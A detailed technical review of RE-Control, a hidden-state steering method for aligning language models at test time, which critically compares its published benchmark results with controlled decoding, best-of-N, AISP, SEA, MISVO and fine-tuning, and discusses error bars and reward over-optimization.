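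Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which estimates the exact token-level score, with controlled decoding on two sets of maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. The methods differed more in drift from the base model, measured by KL divergence, than in accuracy. On the harder set, their method reached 46.7 percent accuracy with a KL divergence of 8.7 nats, compared with 45.3 percent and 26.8 nats for controlled decoding. On the easier set, the figures were 85.1 percent and 3.7 nats, compared with 84.5 percent and 7.4 nats. The exact formula may not account for all of the improvement, because their method also used a different training loss and collected new answers while steering.

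RE-Control penalizes the squared length of its control signal, u_t, rather than a KL divergence between distributions of text. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) show that if the controller added Gaussian noise centred on u_t instead of u_t itself, this penalty would be proportional to the KL divergence of that noise from noise centred on zero. That divergence compares distributions of edits to the hidden states, not distributions of the resulting text.

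Which of two edits has the smaller penalty can depend on which of the two penalties is used. Suppose the token in the worked example is the last one in the answer, so Q is the reward. With β = 1.25, the exact solution gives an expected reward of 0.431, the same as the gradient step.

| | Control signal | Squared length | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | (−0.254, 0.209) | 0.108 | 0.027 |
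| Exact KL solution | (−0.12, 0.36) | 0.144 | 0.023 |

By squared length the gradient step is cheaper, but it changes the model's output more.

### How value errors build up over an answer

So far the value function has been exact, or the best possible given its input. In the example from Rohatgi and colleagues mentioned in the background section, small errors grow with the length of the answer. The base model chooses uniformly among three tokens, a, b and c, and an answer is acceptable if it never contains c, so a correct sampler would use a and b equally often. The learned value is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest token is a, and correct otherwise.

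If ε is 0.1, the sampler chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52 percent. Over 128 tokens it produces about 67 a's on average instead of 64, which is hard to notice because the number normally varies by about 6. Over 2,000 tokens it produces about 1,048 instead of 1,000, and the normal variation is only about 22. Errors that barely matter in RE-Control's 128-token answers could therefore matter a lot in longer ones.

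In a second example, the value function is correct but one token late. It gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so controlled decoding samples from the unchanged base model. The delayed value still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but the decoder can use this only if it can backtrack.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete tokens. At each step it can add a token, with weight equal to the base model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the extended text, or delete the latest token, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current text. If the estimate for a partial answer is too high, the sampler enters it too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two errors offset each other.

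Given enough moves, sampling with backtracking provably brings the distribution of finished answers as close as desired to the exact one. This requires the true reward for finished answers and value estimates that are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. Without the true reward, exact sampling is impossible, but backtracking still prevents errors in the value estimates from compounding.

Backtracking takes more computation than ordinary generation, which needs one move per token. The basic guarantee requires a number of moves that grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, though the paper says this can be reduced to the square. When a small language model wrote Python test cases, backtracking matched the target distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling did (an error of 70 versus 92), but it did no better on the distribution of types.

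The theorems concern reweighting tokens by value, so they don't directly apply to RE-Control's errors. But each of RE-Control's edits in effect reweights the possible next tokens. RE-Control also never backtracks, and a bias that recurs at every token can accumulate in the same way.

### Guarantees that RE-Control lacks

Kong and colleagues do not prove that RE-Control's training converges to the true value function, and they list algorithms with provable convergence as future work. Mudgal and colleagues' convergence result applies to training on the final reward, but RE-Control trains its value function on that function's own predictions at the next token. Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of training is notoriously unstable with deep networks, and that convergence proofs for it need stronger assumptions.

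Kong and colleagues also give no bound on how far the steered text can drift from the base model's, but one follows from the logit shift. If d is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of W u_t, the KL divergence at that token is at most d²/8. In the worked example, this bound is 0.032 nats and the actual divergence is 0.027. The divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 128 edits of 0.027 nats each would add up to about 3.5 nats.

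For comparison, Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, which reaches 3.5 nats at about N = 90. This bound does not depend on the answer's length. RE-Control could compute d at every token and shrink the control signal whenever d exceeded a limit, but the published method fixes only the step size and the number of updates.

No theoretical result covers the value function's accuracy on edited states. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about controlled decoding: a value function that is accurate on the base model's text may be inaccurate on the text that steering produces. To address this, they steer up to a random token, let the base model finish the answer, and add the result to the training data. They prove that a version of this procedure converges to the optimum, provided the network can represent the true distribution of rewards.

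RE-Control would need more than this, because it also evaluates the value function at vectors o_t + u_t that might not arise from any text. Training on answers generated with random edits to the hidden state would supply such vectors. Because o would then no longer depend only on the context, a network given both could learn which edits lead to better tokens.

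## Benchmark results reported by RE-Control's authors

Kong and colleagues claimed that RE-Control aligns a model better than other test-time methods and is competitive with light fine-tuning. They tested it on benchmarks in 2024, using three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, which newer models have since surpassed. The case for value-guided steering began with these results. They are good evidence that steering beats the unaided base model, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives.

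### How the tests worked

Kong and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on prompts from the HH-RLHF test set, and Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B on 1,000 random test prompts from SHP. They also ran a smaller transfer test on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions.

The main measure is the win rate against the dataset's preferred answer. The researchers sampled 300 HH-RLHF prompts and showed GPT-4 the method's answer and the dataset's preferred answer in random order. GPT-4 scored each from 1 to 10, and the method won if its answer scored higher. They give the sample size only for HH-RLHF, but every SHP win rate also matches a whole number of wins out of 300.

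Ties do not count as wins, so two equally good sets of answers can each have a win rate below 50 percent. If GPT-4 gave both sets equal scores on a fifth of the prompts, for example, each would win 40 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues do not report how often ties occurred. They also compared each method only with the dataset's answers, not with the other methods. Two methods could each beat the dataset's answers 75 percent of the time even if GPT-4 would always prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

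Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time. Random disagreement would mostly make differences between methods harder to see, but a consistent bias toward one kind of answer could favour one method. Kong and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rate the level of detail alongside harmlessness and helpfulness, and then listed detail again among the criteria. That probably favours longer answers, and they do not report answer lengths.

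In several of the paper's printed examples, RE-Control's answer is much longer than that of the base model, Vicuna. When a user asks for a gun to carry concealed without a permit, Vicuna refuses in one sentence. RE-Control refuses in the same words and adds three sentences about the law and safety. When a user asks how to stage a car accident for the insurance money, Vicuna stops after "It is not", while RE-Control explains that this is fraud. The extra length is useful in the insurance example but arguably padding in the gun example.

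### Reward, diversity and coherence

The other three measures come from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, a method that also serves as one of the baselines.

Average reward is the mean score that the reward model gives to a method's answers. On HH-RLHF, RE-Control raised Vicuna's average from 5.894 to 6.214. If every answer gained that 0.32, the usual formula for converting reward differences into preferences implies that a labeler would prefer the steered answer about 58 percent of the time. But the same reward model guided the steering, so the average also rises when steering produces answers that the model overrates. Khanov and colleagues report that their LLaMA-7B reward model, which appears to be the one Kong and colleagues used for HH-RLHF, picked the preferred answer only 74.58 percent of the time on validation data.

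Diversity divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number, separately for sequences of two, three and four words, then multiplies the three fractions. The text "I am not sure. I am not sure." has seven word pairs, of which four are distinct. Its full score is 4/7 × 4/6 × 4/5, or about 0.30. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" scores 1, the maximum, and the same words in random order would too. Diversity therefore detects heavily repetitive text but misses most other faults.

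Coherence is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer, both produced by a model called SimCSE. It is high when the two texts are about similar things, so an answer that repeated the prompt would score 1. A good answer could score low if it changed the subject. On SHP, adding a short instruction to Vicuna's prompt lowered coherence from 0.657 to 0.570 but raised the win rate from 40.3 to 56.6 percent.

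Other papers use the names "diversity" and "coherence" for different measures. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) computes diversity from word pairs only, across a whole collection of answers, and computes coherence by comparing neighbouring sentences within one answer. Its scores are therefore not comparable with RE-Control's.

### The baselines

Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with the unaided base model and four other test-time methods:

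- Prompting adds an instruction to the prompt. On HH-RLHF it describes an assistant that "gives helpful, detailed, and polite answers".
- For static steering, Kong and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the reward from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and used its weights as the fixed direction.
- ARGS is a form of controlled decoding. For each of the ten likeliest next tokens, it adds a weighted reward-model score for the text so far to the base model's own score. The reward model has to split text into tokens in the same way as the base model, so Kong and colleagues could run ARGS only on Vicuna.
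- Prefix-scored controlled decoding replaces the reward model with a value function.

The static steering baseline differs from RE-Control in its training data as well as in being static. Its regression is trained only on the ends of prompts, whereas RE-Control's value function is trained on every token of the answers. Such a regression learns which prompts tend to get high-scoring answers, and the resulting direction does not necessarily favour better tokens. Kong and colleagues attribute RE-Control's lead over static steering to its ability to adjust the push at each token, but the lead could also come from the better training data. Testing a fixed vector derived from the same value function would have separated the two explanations.

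For the prefix-scored baseline, Kong and colleagues reused RE-Control's own value function, while Mudgal and colleagues had fine-tuned a whole language model for the purpose. The baseline is therefore useful for comparing editing hidden states with reweighting tokens using the same predictions, but it doesn't test controlled decoding at its best. Kong and colleagues also tuned the strengths of RE-Control and static steering on validation data, but used default settings for controlled decoding, with ten candidates and a weight of 1. On SHP with Vicuna, the prefix-scored method raised the reward only from −5.68 to −5.62 and the win rate from 40.3 to 41.0 percent. A larger weight might have had more effect.

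### The main results

Each cell below gives the win rate in percent, followed by the average reward. Rewards are comparable only within a dataset.

| Method | HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | HH-RLHF, Falcon-7B | SHP, Vicuna-7B | SHP, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6 / 5.894 | 42.3 / 3.439 | 40.3 / −5.68 | 56.3 / −4.64 |
| Prompting | 66.0 / 5.913 | 52.3 / 4.010 | 56.6 / −4.83 | 59.6 / −4.45 |
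| Static steering | 64.3 / 5.907 | 52.6 / 3.449 | 49.3 / −5.65 | 57.0 / −4.49 |
| ARGS | 72.3 / 5.458 | not run | 55.6 / −5.65 | not run |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 74.6 / 6.105 | 49.6 / 4.397 | 41.0 / −5.62 | 64.0 / −4.41 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 / 6.214 | 58.0 / 3.512 | 58.0 / −5.38 | 71.0 / −4.39 |
| Prefix-scored decoding + prompting | 74.3 / 6.120 | 51.6 / 3.619 | 56.3 / −4.88 | 68.0 / −4.25 |
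| RE-Control + prompting | 80.3 / 6.267 | 62.6 / 4.083 | 63.6 / −4.63 | 77.0 / −4.14 |

Among the methods that did not use prompting, RE-Control had the highest win rate in all four settings, and adding the instruction raised it by 5 to 6 points in each. Without prompting, RE-Control's diversity and coherence scores stayed within about 0.01 of the base model's, so steering at these strengths did not make the text noticeably more repetitive or less related to the prompt.

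Kong and colleagues report that RE-Control with prompting beat the strongest baseline by 7.6, 19.0, 12.4 and 13.2 percent in relative terms. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the win rate rose from 74.6 to 80.3 percent, a gain of 5.7 percentage points, or 7.6 percent of 74.6. The other three gains are 10.0, 7.0 and 9.0 points. The 19.0 percent gain is on Falcon, where the strongest baseline was static steering without prompting. Kong and colleagues did not test static steering with prompting, so this gain combines the effects of a better prompt and a different kind of steering.

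### Sampling error

The results have no error bars. In the checklist that accompanies the published paper, Kong and colleagues explain that computing them would be too expensive for large language models. Repeating the training runs would indeed take a lot of computation, but the error from using only 300 prompts follows directly from the win rate. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

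√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a win rate of 75.6 percent on 300 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points and the margin is about 5 points. When comparing two methods, the squared standard errors add up, which makes the margin for a difference about 7 to 8 points.

RE-Control's leads without prompting, in percentage points calculated from the whole numbers of wins, are:

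| Setting | Over base model | Over prompting | Over static steering | Over prefix-scored decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 18.0 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Falcon-7B | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 17.7 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | 14.7 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 7.0 |

All four gains over the base model are well outside the margin. Five of the other twelve leads fall within it, including the best-known one, 75.6 percent against 74.6 percent on HH-RLHF with Vicuna.

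Miller recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt, which reduces the error when they tend to succeed on the same prompts. This could settle some of the closer comparisons, but not RE-Control's one-point lead over controlled decoding, which is 227 wins against 224. In the most favourable case, RE-Control won every prompt that controlled decoding won, plus three more. If the two methods were equally good, three disagreements would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Without pairing, it would take more than 14,000 prompts to distinguish a one-point lead from chance, and the HH-RLHF test set has only 8,550 examples.

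Averaging scores over several answers to each prompt would also reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2 on a coding benchmark of 164 questions.

The evidence for RE-Control is stronger when the four settings are pooled. If the settings are treated as independent, RE-Control leads prompting by 7.0 points and prefix-scored decoding by 8.3, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Much of the lead over prefix-scored decoding comes from SHP with Vicuna, where that baseline had almost no effect. The margins of error exclude variation from retraining the value function, since Kong and colleagues report one result per setting.

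### Where reward and win rate disagree

RE-Control is supposed to improve answers by raising their reward, but average reward and win rate often rank methods differently. On Falcon, prefix-scored decoding raised the average reward from 3.439 to 4.397, while RE-Control raised it only to 3.512. But RE-Control won 58.0 percent of its comparisons, while prefix-scored decoding won 49.6 percent. Prefix-scored decoding also reduced diversity from 0.705 to 0.648. In the June 2024 preprint, Kong and colleagues suggested that prefix-scored decoding might be over-optimizing the reward, but they dropped this remark from the published version.

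Over-optimization could explain why a large gain in reward raised win rate only modestly, but not why RE-Control's win rate rose by 15.7 points when its reward hardly changed. The result for static steering on Falcon is even harder to explain, because win rate rose by 10.3 points with a reward gain of 0.01. GPT-4's judgments may reflect a quality that the reward model doesn't measure, such as detail. The two measures also use different samples, because Kong and colleagues averaged the reward over all the test answers and GPT-4 judged only 300.

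Prompting increased the learned reward more than RE-Control did on Falcon and on SHP with Vicuna, even though RE-Control is designed to maximize that reward. On SHP with Vicuna, one generic instruction raised the reward by 0.85 and RE-Control raised it by 0.30, with almost the same win rate.

The ARGS result on HH-RLHF is also odd because ARGS chooses tokens partly by their reward, yet it reduced Vicuna's average reward from 5.894 to 5.458, below every other method. Khanov and colleagues had reported a 19.56 percent increase over greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) on their own model, with a reward weight of 1.5 instead of 1. Perhaps the reward model's scores for unfinished text were misleading on Vicuna's answers. GPT-4 still preferred ARGS's answers to those in the dataset 72.3 percent of the time, so the average reward from this reward model is a poor guide to GPT-4's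 preferences.

### The comparison with PPO and DPO

Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and DPO. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA | 6.048 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
| PPO with LoRA | 6.089 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.214 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

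The preprint claimed that RE-Control achieved a higher GPT-4 win rate and a higher average reward than both. The published version makes a softer claim, which fits the evidence better. It calls RE-Control "a competitive alternative" to LoRA-based fine-tuning and adds that fine-tuning remains preferable for users who need fast responses.

Both fine-tuned models used LoRA matrices of rank 8 and trained for at most 10,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.000014 for PPO and 0.000001 for DPO. The DPO rate is typical of full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. Kong and colleagues describe no search over these settings, although they tuned RE-Control's step size and number of updates. PPO optimizes the reward directly, so its gain of only 0.195 over the base model suggests a weak or heavily restrained run. The prefix-scored decoding baseline scored slightly higher than PPO, at 6.105.

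The choice of measure also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because DPO does not use the reward model. The table gives only one result per method and does not show how far each method drifted from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues, by contrast, trained PPO and DPO several times with different penalties and compared win rates at equal KL divergence. When Ashrafi and colleagues later reran RE-Control with newer judges, their LoRA-trained DPO models had the higher win rate in most comparisons.

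Kong and colleagues point out that the ARGS results followed a similar pattern. Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with fine-tuning on SHP, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and found average rewards of 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. The agreement adds little support, because Khanov and colleagues also scored the answers with the reward model that guided ARGS. Their DPO model scored only 0.096 for diversity, so its answers were extremely repetitive and its training had probably gone wrong.

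### The missing best-of-N baseline

Kong and colleagues did not include best-of-N in any of these comparisons, although they already had the base model and reward model it requires. Including it would have shown whether steering achieves more than reranking sampled responses.

Earlier results gave good reason to include best-of-N in the comparison. When Mudgal and colleagues tested controlled decoding on helpfulness and harmlessness, reweighting one token at a time barely improved on the other methods. Choosing between blocks of text did much better, but still fell short of best-of-N at equal KL divergence. The prefix-scored baseline in Kong and colleagues' tests reweights one token at a time, so they compared RE-Control with the weakest of these three options. RE-Control ran much faster than controlled decoding in their tests, but they did not time best-of-N, which can generate its candidates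 in parallel.

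## Comparisons run by other teams, including against reranking

Kanai and colleagues ran the comparison with reranking that Kong and colleagues had left out. They tested RE-Control, best-of-N and their own method, AISP, on SHP and HH-RLHF. RE-Control had a much lower average reward than the other two in every setting. But AISP and best-of-N each selected from 1,024 answers per prompt while RE-Control generated one, and Kanai and colleagues did little to tune RE-Control's steering. Their results show that reranking many answers raises the reward far more than RE-Control does, but they don't show which method is better when both use the same amount of compute.

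### How AISP works

AISP stands for adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits, where "pre-logits" is another name for final hidden states. Like RE-Control, it adds a vector to the final hidden state at every token. It has no value function to supply these vectors, so it searches for them separately for each prompt.

In the first round, AISP generates n answers. At every token of every answer, it adds a random vector to the final hidden state and then takes the most likely token. The reward model scores the finished answers, and AISP shifts the mean of the random vectors towards the ones that led to high scores. The next round draws new vectors around the shifted mean. After κ rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring answer from any round.

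Let v_t^i be the vector added at token t of answer i. AISP draws it from a Gaussian distribution with mean u_t, which starts at zero, and variance σ² in every entry. If answer i has reward r_i, the update is

u_t ← Σ_i w_i v_t^i

w_i ∝ exp( r_i/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) Σ_t u_t · v_t^i )

with the weights w_i rescaled to sum to one. The settings λ and α belong to AISP, and α is not a step size here. A smaller λ concentrates the weight on the best answers. The second term favours vectors that would also have been likely without steering, which pulls the mean back towards zero. Kanai and colleagues chose values of α between 0.999 and 0.99999, so this pull had at most a thousandth of its full strength.

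The second term is zero in the first round because every u_t is zero. Suppose three answers have rewards of −1.4, −1.7 and −2.0. With λ = 0.3, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent. With λ = 0.1, the best answer gets 95 percent.

As λ approaches zero, the best answer gets all the weight. Kanai and colleagues prove that a single round of AISP then becomes best-of-N, with candidates that come from random noise instead of ordinary sampling. In practice, a single round is best-of-N for any λ, because AISP returns the best answer it has scored and the weights only affect later rounds. Best-of-N with noise scored about as well as best-of-N with ordinary sampling, so the noise produces reasonable candidates.

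AISP's control signals depend only on a token's position in the answer. The tenth mean vector applies to the tenth token, whatever the first nine tokens were, and AISP has to repeat its search for each new prompt. RE-Control's value function can respond to the text so far and needs training only once.

### AISP and best-of-N against RE-Control

Kanai and colleagues used 1,000 random test prompts from each dataset and limited answers to 128 tokens. AISP ran 32 rounds of 32 answers, and best-of-N sampled 1,024 answers. The table gives average rewards over three trials, with UltraRM as the reward model.

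| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-N | AISP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −1.46 | −5.67 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | −2.38 | −1.39 | −9.28 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | −3.43 | −2.39 | −9.97 |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −2.86 | −4.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | −2.62 | −2.45 | −7.54 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma3-4B | −2.60 | −2.18 | −9.00 |

They repeated all six tests with a second reward model, Eurus, guiding the methods, while UltraRM still scored the final answers. This is a harder test because the methods could no longer benefit from UltraRM's mistakes. RE-Control again scored lowest of the three every time. AISP still beat best-of-N, but in all six cases by less than when UltraRM did both jobs. On SHP with Llama3-8B, for example, its lead fell from 0.99 to 0.25. Some of AISP's extra reward therefore probably reflects the preferences of one reward model more than the quality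 of the answers.

GPT-4's judgments also favoured AISP only slightly. Kanai and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers from AISP and best-of-N for 100 prompts, in three trials. On SHP with Llama3-8B and UltraRM, AISP won 51.3 percent of the comparisons and best-of-N won 42.0 percent. With Vicuna the figures were 35.3 and 34.3 percent. AISP led in nine of the twelve settings, tied in two and lost one. AISP also needs many samples per prompt to outperform best-of-N. With 512, it had the higher average reward in only seven of the twelve settings.

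AISP moves much further from the base model than reranking does. With the settings from the main SHP test on Llama3-8B, its KL divergence was about 91 nats, while the upper bound for best-of-1,024 is 5.9 nats. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first describes the model under the final control signals and the second the whole procedure of sampling and choosing, but the gap is large enough to make over-optimization a concern.

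### Why RE-Control did worse than in its own paper

Kong and colleagues reported that RE-Control raised Vicuna's average UltraRM reward on SHP from −5.68 to −5.38. Kanai and colleagues got −5.67 with RE-Control but did not report an unsteered score. If their unsteered score was similar to Kong and colleagues', RE-Control had almost no effect in their test.

Their measurements of KL divergence are consistent with this. On 100 SHP prompts, RE-Control had a KL divergence of 0.172 nats from the base model and an average reward of −9.30, which matches the Llama3-8B result. For comparison, choosing the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of at most 0.193 nats. At this strength, steering left most of the model's answers unchanged.

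Kong and colleagues reported a reward of −4.64 for the unsteered Llama3-8B, while Kanai and colleagues got −9.28 after steering. Such weak steering is unlikely to explain the lower reward. The two teams more likely started from different models. Kanai and colleagues do not say whether their Llama-3-8B was the instruction-tuned version. The untuned version, which has learned only to continue text, would probably give much worse answers to Reddit questions. If they used it, the two papers' Llama rows cannot be compared. Best-of-N and AISP used the same base model as RE-Control, so those three methods can still be compared with one another.

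Kanai and colleagues report in their appendix that they tuned RE-Control by searching over the value function's learning rate. They used three layers and took every other setting from the published code. Kong and colleagues had tuned the step size and number of updates separately for each base model and dataset, but they had not tested Gemma, so there were no published settings for it.

Fixed settings are a particular problem when the reward model changes. Eurus gives scores on a much wider scale than UltraRM, and Kanai and colleagues had to set AISP's λ between 60 and 480 for Eurus, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for UltraRM. RE-Control's gradients grow with the scale of the rewards, so the same step size should produce far larger edits with Eurus. In the RE-Control runs with Eurus on HH-RLHF, Vicuna's diversity fell to 0.072 and its coherence to 0.031, which means its answers were highly repetitive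 and had almost nothing to do with the prompts. Gemma's diversity was close to zero.

On SHP with Vicuna, the Eurus run went better. Diversity and coherence stayed normal, and the answers scored −5.24 under UltraRM, higher than the −5.67 from the run guided by UltraRM itself. Larger edits might explain this too. If so, the UltraRM run steered too weakly and some Eurus runs far too strongly, and a search over step sizes could have improved both.

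Like RE-Control, the ARGS baseline, a form of controlled decoding, did badly. It scored −11.97 on SHP with Vicuna, while Kong and colleagues had reported −5.65. Kanai and colleagues searched reward weights from 0.00001 to 1,000 but chose among them using only ten prompts. They probably picked a bad value, because a weight near zero would have left the base model's answers nearly unchanged.

Ashrafi and colleagues also reran RE-Control without tuning it for each base model, using the same steering settings for every model and for both their own method and the baselines. Both reruns are therefore better evidence of how RE-Control performs with default settings than of how well it can perform.

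### What a comparison at equal cost would need

Even if RE-Control's published gain is correct, reranking as few as two answers might match it. If the rewards of different answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,024 answers is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two is 0.56 above it. On SHP with Vicuna, best-of-1,024 scored 3.9 above the unsteered average that Kong and colleagues reported. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, so choosing the better of two answers would add about 0.7. The same calculation with Kanai and colleagues' result for 512 samples gives a gain of about 0.6. Both estimates are around twice RE-Control's published gain of 0.30.

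This estimate is rough because it combines scores from two teams and real rewards do not exactly follow a normal distribution. But two samples is about the right number to compare with, since Kong and colleagues found that a steered answer took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as an unsteered one.

A proper test would run the unsteered model, RE-Control and best-of-N on the same prompts, with RE-Control's step size and number of updates tuned for each base model and reward model. Best-of-N would get as many samples as it could generate and score with the computation one steered answer takes. When more computation is available, the test should also rerank several steered answers, because steering and reranking can work together, as they did for sentiment in PPLM.

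A comparison of compute should include training. According to Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control used 349,000 SHP prompts for training. With one answer per prompt, that is about as many answers as best-of-1,024 generates for 341 prompts. A busy service would soon save more compute than training used, but someone with a few hundred questions would not. A judge other than the guiding reward model should compare the answers, since both methods exploit that model's errors.

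### SEA: revising a whole answer by gradient

RE-Control's best result in another team's tests comes from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced simple energy adaptation (SEA), which revises a complete answer instead of steering it token by token.

SEA begins with an ordinary answer from the base model and keeps the logits at every position. It treats these logits as continuous numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to increase

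log p(y|x) + a · r(x, y)

where p is the base model's probability of the answer, r is its reward and a sets the weight of the reward. Each step follows the gradient and adds a little random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. With enough steps it would sample from the exact optimum under a KL penalty, but SEA stops well before that. It then converts the logits back into text and asks the model to fix repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

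SEA takes its gradient from the reward model itself, so it doesn't need a value function to forecast how an answer will end. It can also change an early token based on what comes later in the answer, which RE-Control cannot do. But each step requires backpropagation through both the base model and the reward model.

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues compared SEA with RE-Control on AdvBench (520 harmful requests), 100 questions from TruthfulQA, and HH-RLHF. The base model was Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The best-of-64 results below come from their main tests, which used the same base model. Chunk-level beam search, another baseline, extends several partial answers by eight tokens at a time and keeps those with the highest reward.

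| Method | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (%) | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.42 | 62 | 66.67 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.85 | 72 | not reported |
| Chunk-level beam search | 6.35 | 64 | 75.00 |
| RE-Control | 7.70 | 74 | 80.00 |
| SEA | 3.85 | 76 | 83.33 |

Here RE-Control did as well as best-of-64 while generating a single answer. It gave 40 harmful answers on AdvBench, compared with 46 for best-of-64, and two more truthful answers on TruthfulQA. Both differences are well within sampling error, but the drop from the base model's 75 harmful answers to 40 is probably too large to be sampling error. The win rates, apparently measured against the dataset's preferred answers, are less informative because they could have come from as few as 60 prompts.

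These results are compatible with the large gaps in reward that Kanai and colleagues found, because a higher reward doesn't always mean a safer answer. When Yuan and colleagues doubled best-of-N from 32 to 64 samples, the average reward on AdvBench rose from −5.00 to −4.29, but the share of harmful answers went from 8.65 to 8.85 percent. If refusals count as harmless, a controller that makes them more likely can reduce the share of harmful answers without reaching the rewards that come from reranking many samples. Yuan and colleagues do not report RE-Control's average reward or the settings they used for it.

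SEA's lead also comes only partly from following the reward gradient. On AdvBench with a one-billion-parameter base model, SEA cut harmful answers from 65.96 to 5.58 percent, and to 19.62 percent with the reward removed. Yuan and colleagues attribute the reduction without the reward to the random exploration in Langevin dynamics. The final rewriting step, which best-of-N lacked, could also have contributed.

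### Learning control signals from rewards and preferences

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, introduced MISVO, another method that searches for control signals separately for each prompt. Its update rule is close to what RE-Control would do with a perfect value function. MISVO samples K steered answers, scores them, and moves the control signal at position t in the direction

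(1/K) Σ_i (R_i − R̄_i)(w_{y_i} − w̄_i)

Here R_i is the reward of answer i and R̄_i is the average reward of the other answers. The vector w_{y_i} is the row of W for answer i's token at this position, and w̄_i is the average row, weighted by the token probabilities. Tokens from better-than-average answers therefore move the hidden state in the direction of their rows.

On average, MISVO's gradient estimate equals the exact gradient of the expected reward. MISVO doesn't train a network to predict rewards from hidden states, so its estimate lacks the misleading second term that such a network introduces. Its rewards also come from steered answers, so they take later edits into account, which RE-Control's value function does not. However, MISVO needs hundreds of scored answers for every prompt.

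MISVO also replaces the penalty on the squared length of the control signal with half the variance of the logit shifts W u_t, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For small edits, this penalty closely approximates the KL divergence. In the earlier example, squared length ranked the two competing edits in the wrong order. The new penalty gives 0.025 and 0.021, close to the true KL divergences of 0.027 and 0.023.

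Entesari and colleagues gave MISVO, AISP and best-of-N the same number of samples per prompt, either 256 or 1,024 depending on the model. On SHP, MISVO had the highest reward on three of four base models and AISP on the fourth. Best-of-N came last on all four. On a set of Python programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, best-of-N did better:

| Base model | Best-of-N (%) | AISP, better setting (%) | MISVO (%) |
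|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

A bad answer is less likely to pass unit tests than to get a high score from a learned reward model. On unit tests, AISP's advantage over reranking disappeared, and MISVO's was at most a few points on 120 problems.

Entesari and colleagues also tried MISVO with the squared-length penalty from RE-Control's objective. On 100 SHP prompts, this version reached an average reward of 8.39, below best-of-N at 8.89 and standard MISVO at 9.60. Its KL divergence was 0.92 nats, compared with 47.5 for standard MISVO, so the penalty may have been too strong. The team left RE-Control itself out of their comparisons because of limited computing resources. They say their experiments with it gave inferior results, but give no figures.

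Steering can also be trained directly on preferences, without a reward model or a search for each prompt. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first switch off the model's attention heads and other components one at a time to find which ones help or hinder a preferred behaviour. They then train small controllers at a few of these components with a DPO-like loss, keeping the base model's weights fixed. A controller is either a fixed vector or a linear function of the local hidden state, and has between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total, compared with about 34 million for RE-Control's three-layer value function.

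They did not test RE-Control but compared their controllers with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. With GPT-J-6B as the base model, summaries from the linear controllers beat human-written ones 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for DPO and 44.4 percent for the model with neither. Adding a controller to the DPO model raised its win rate to 68.6 percent. They used DPO models that others had already released, so the two methods did not have the same training data or computation.

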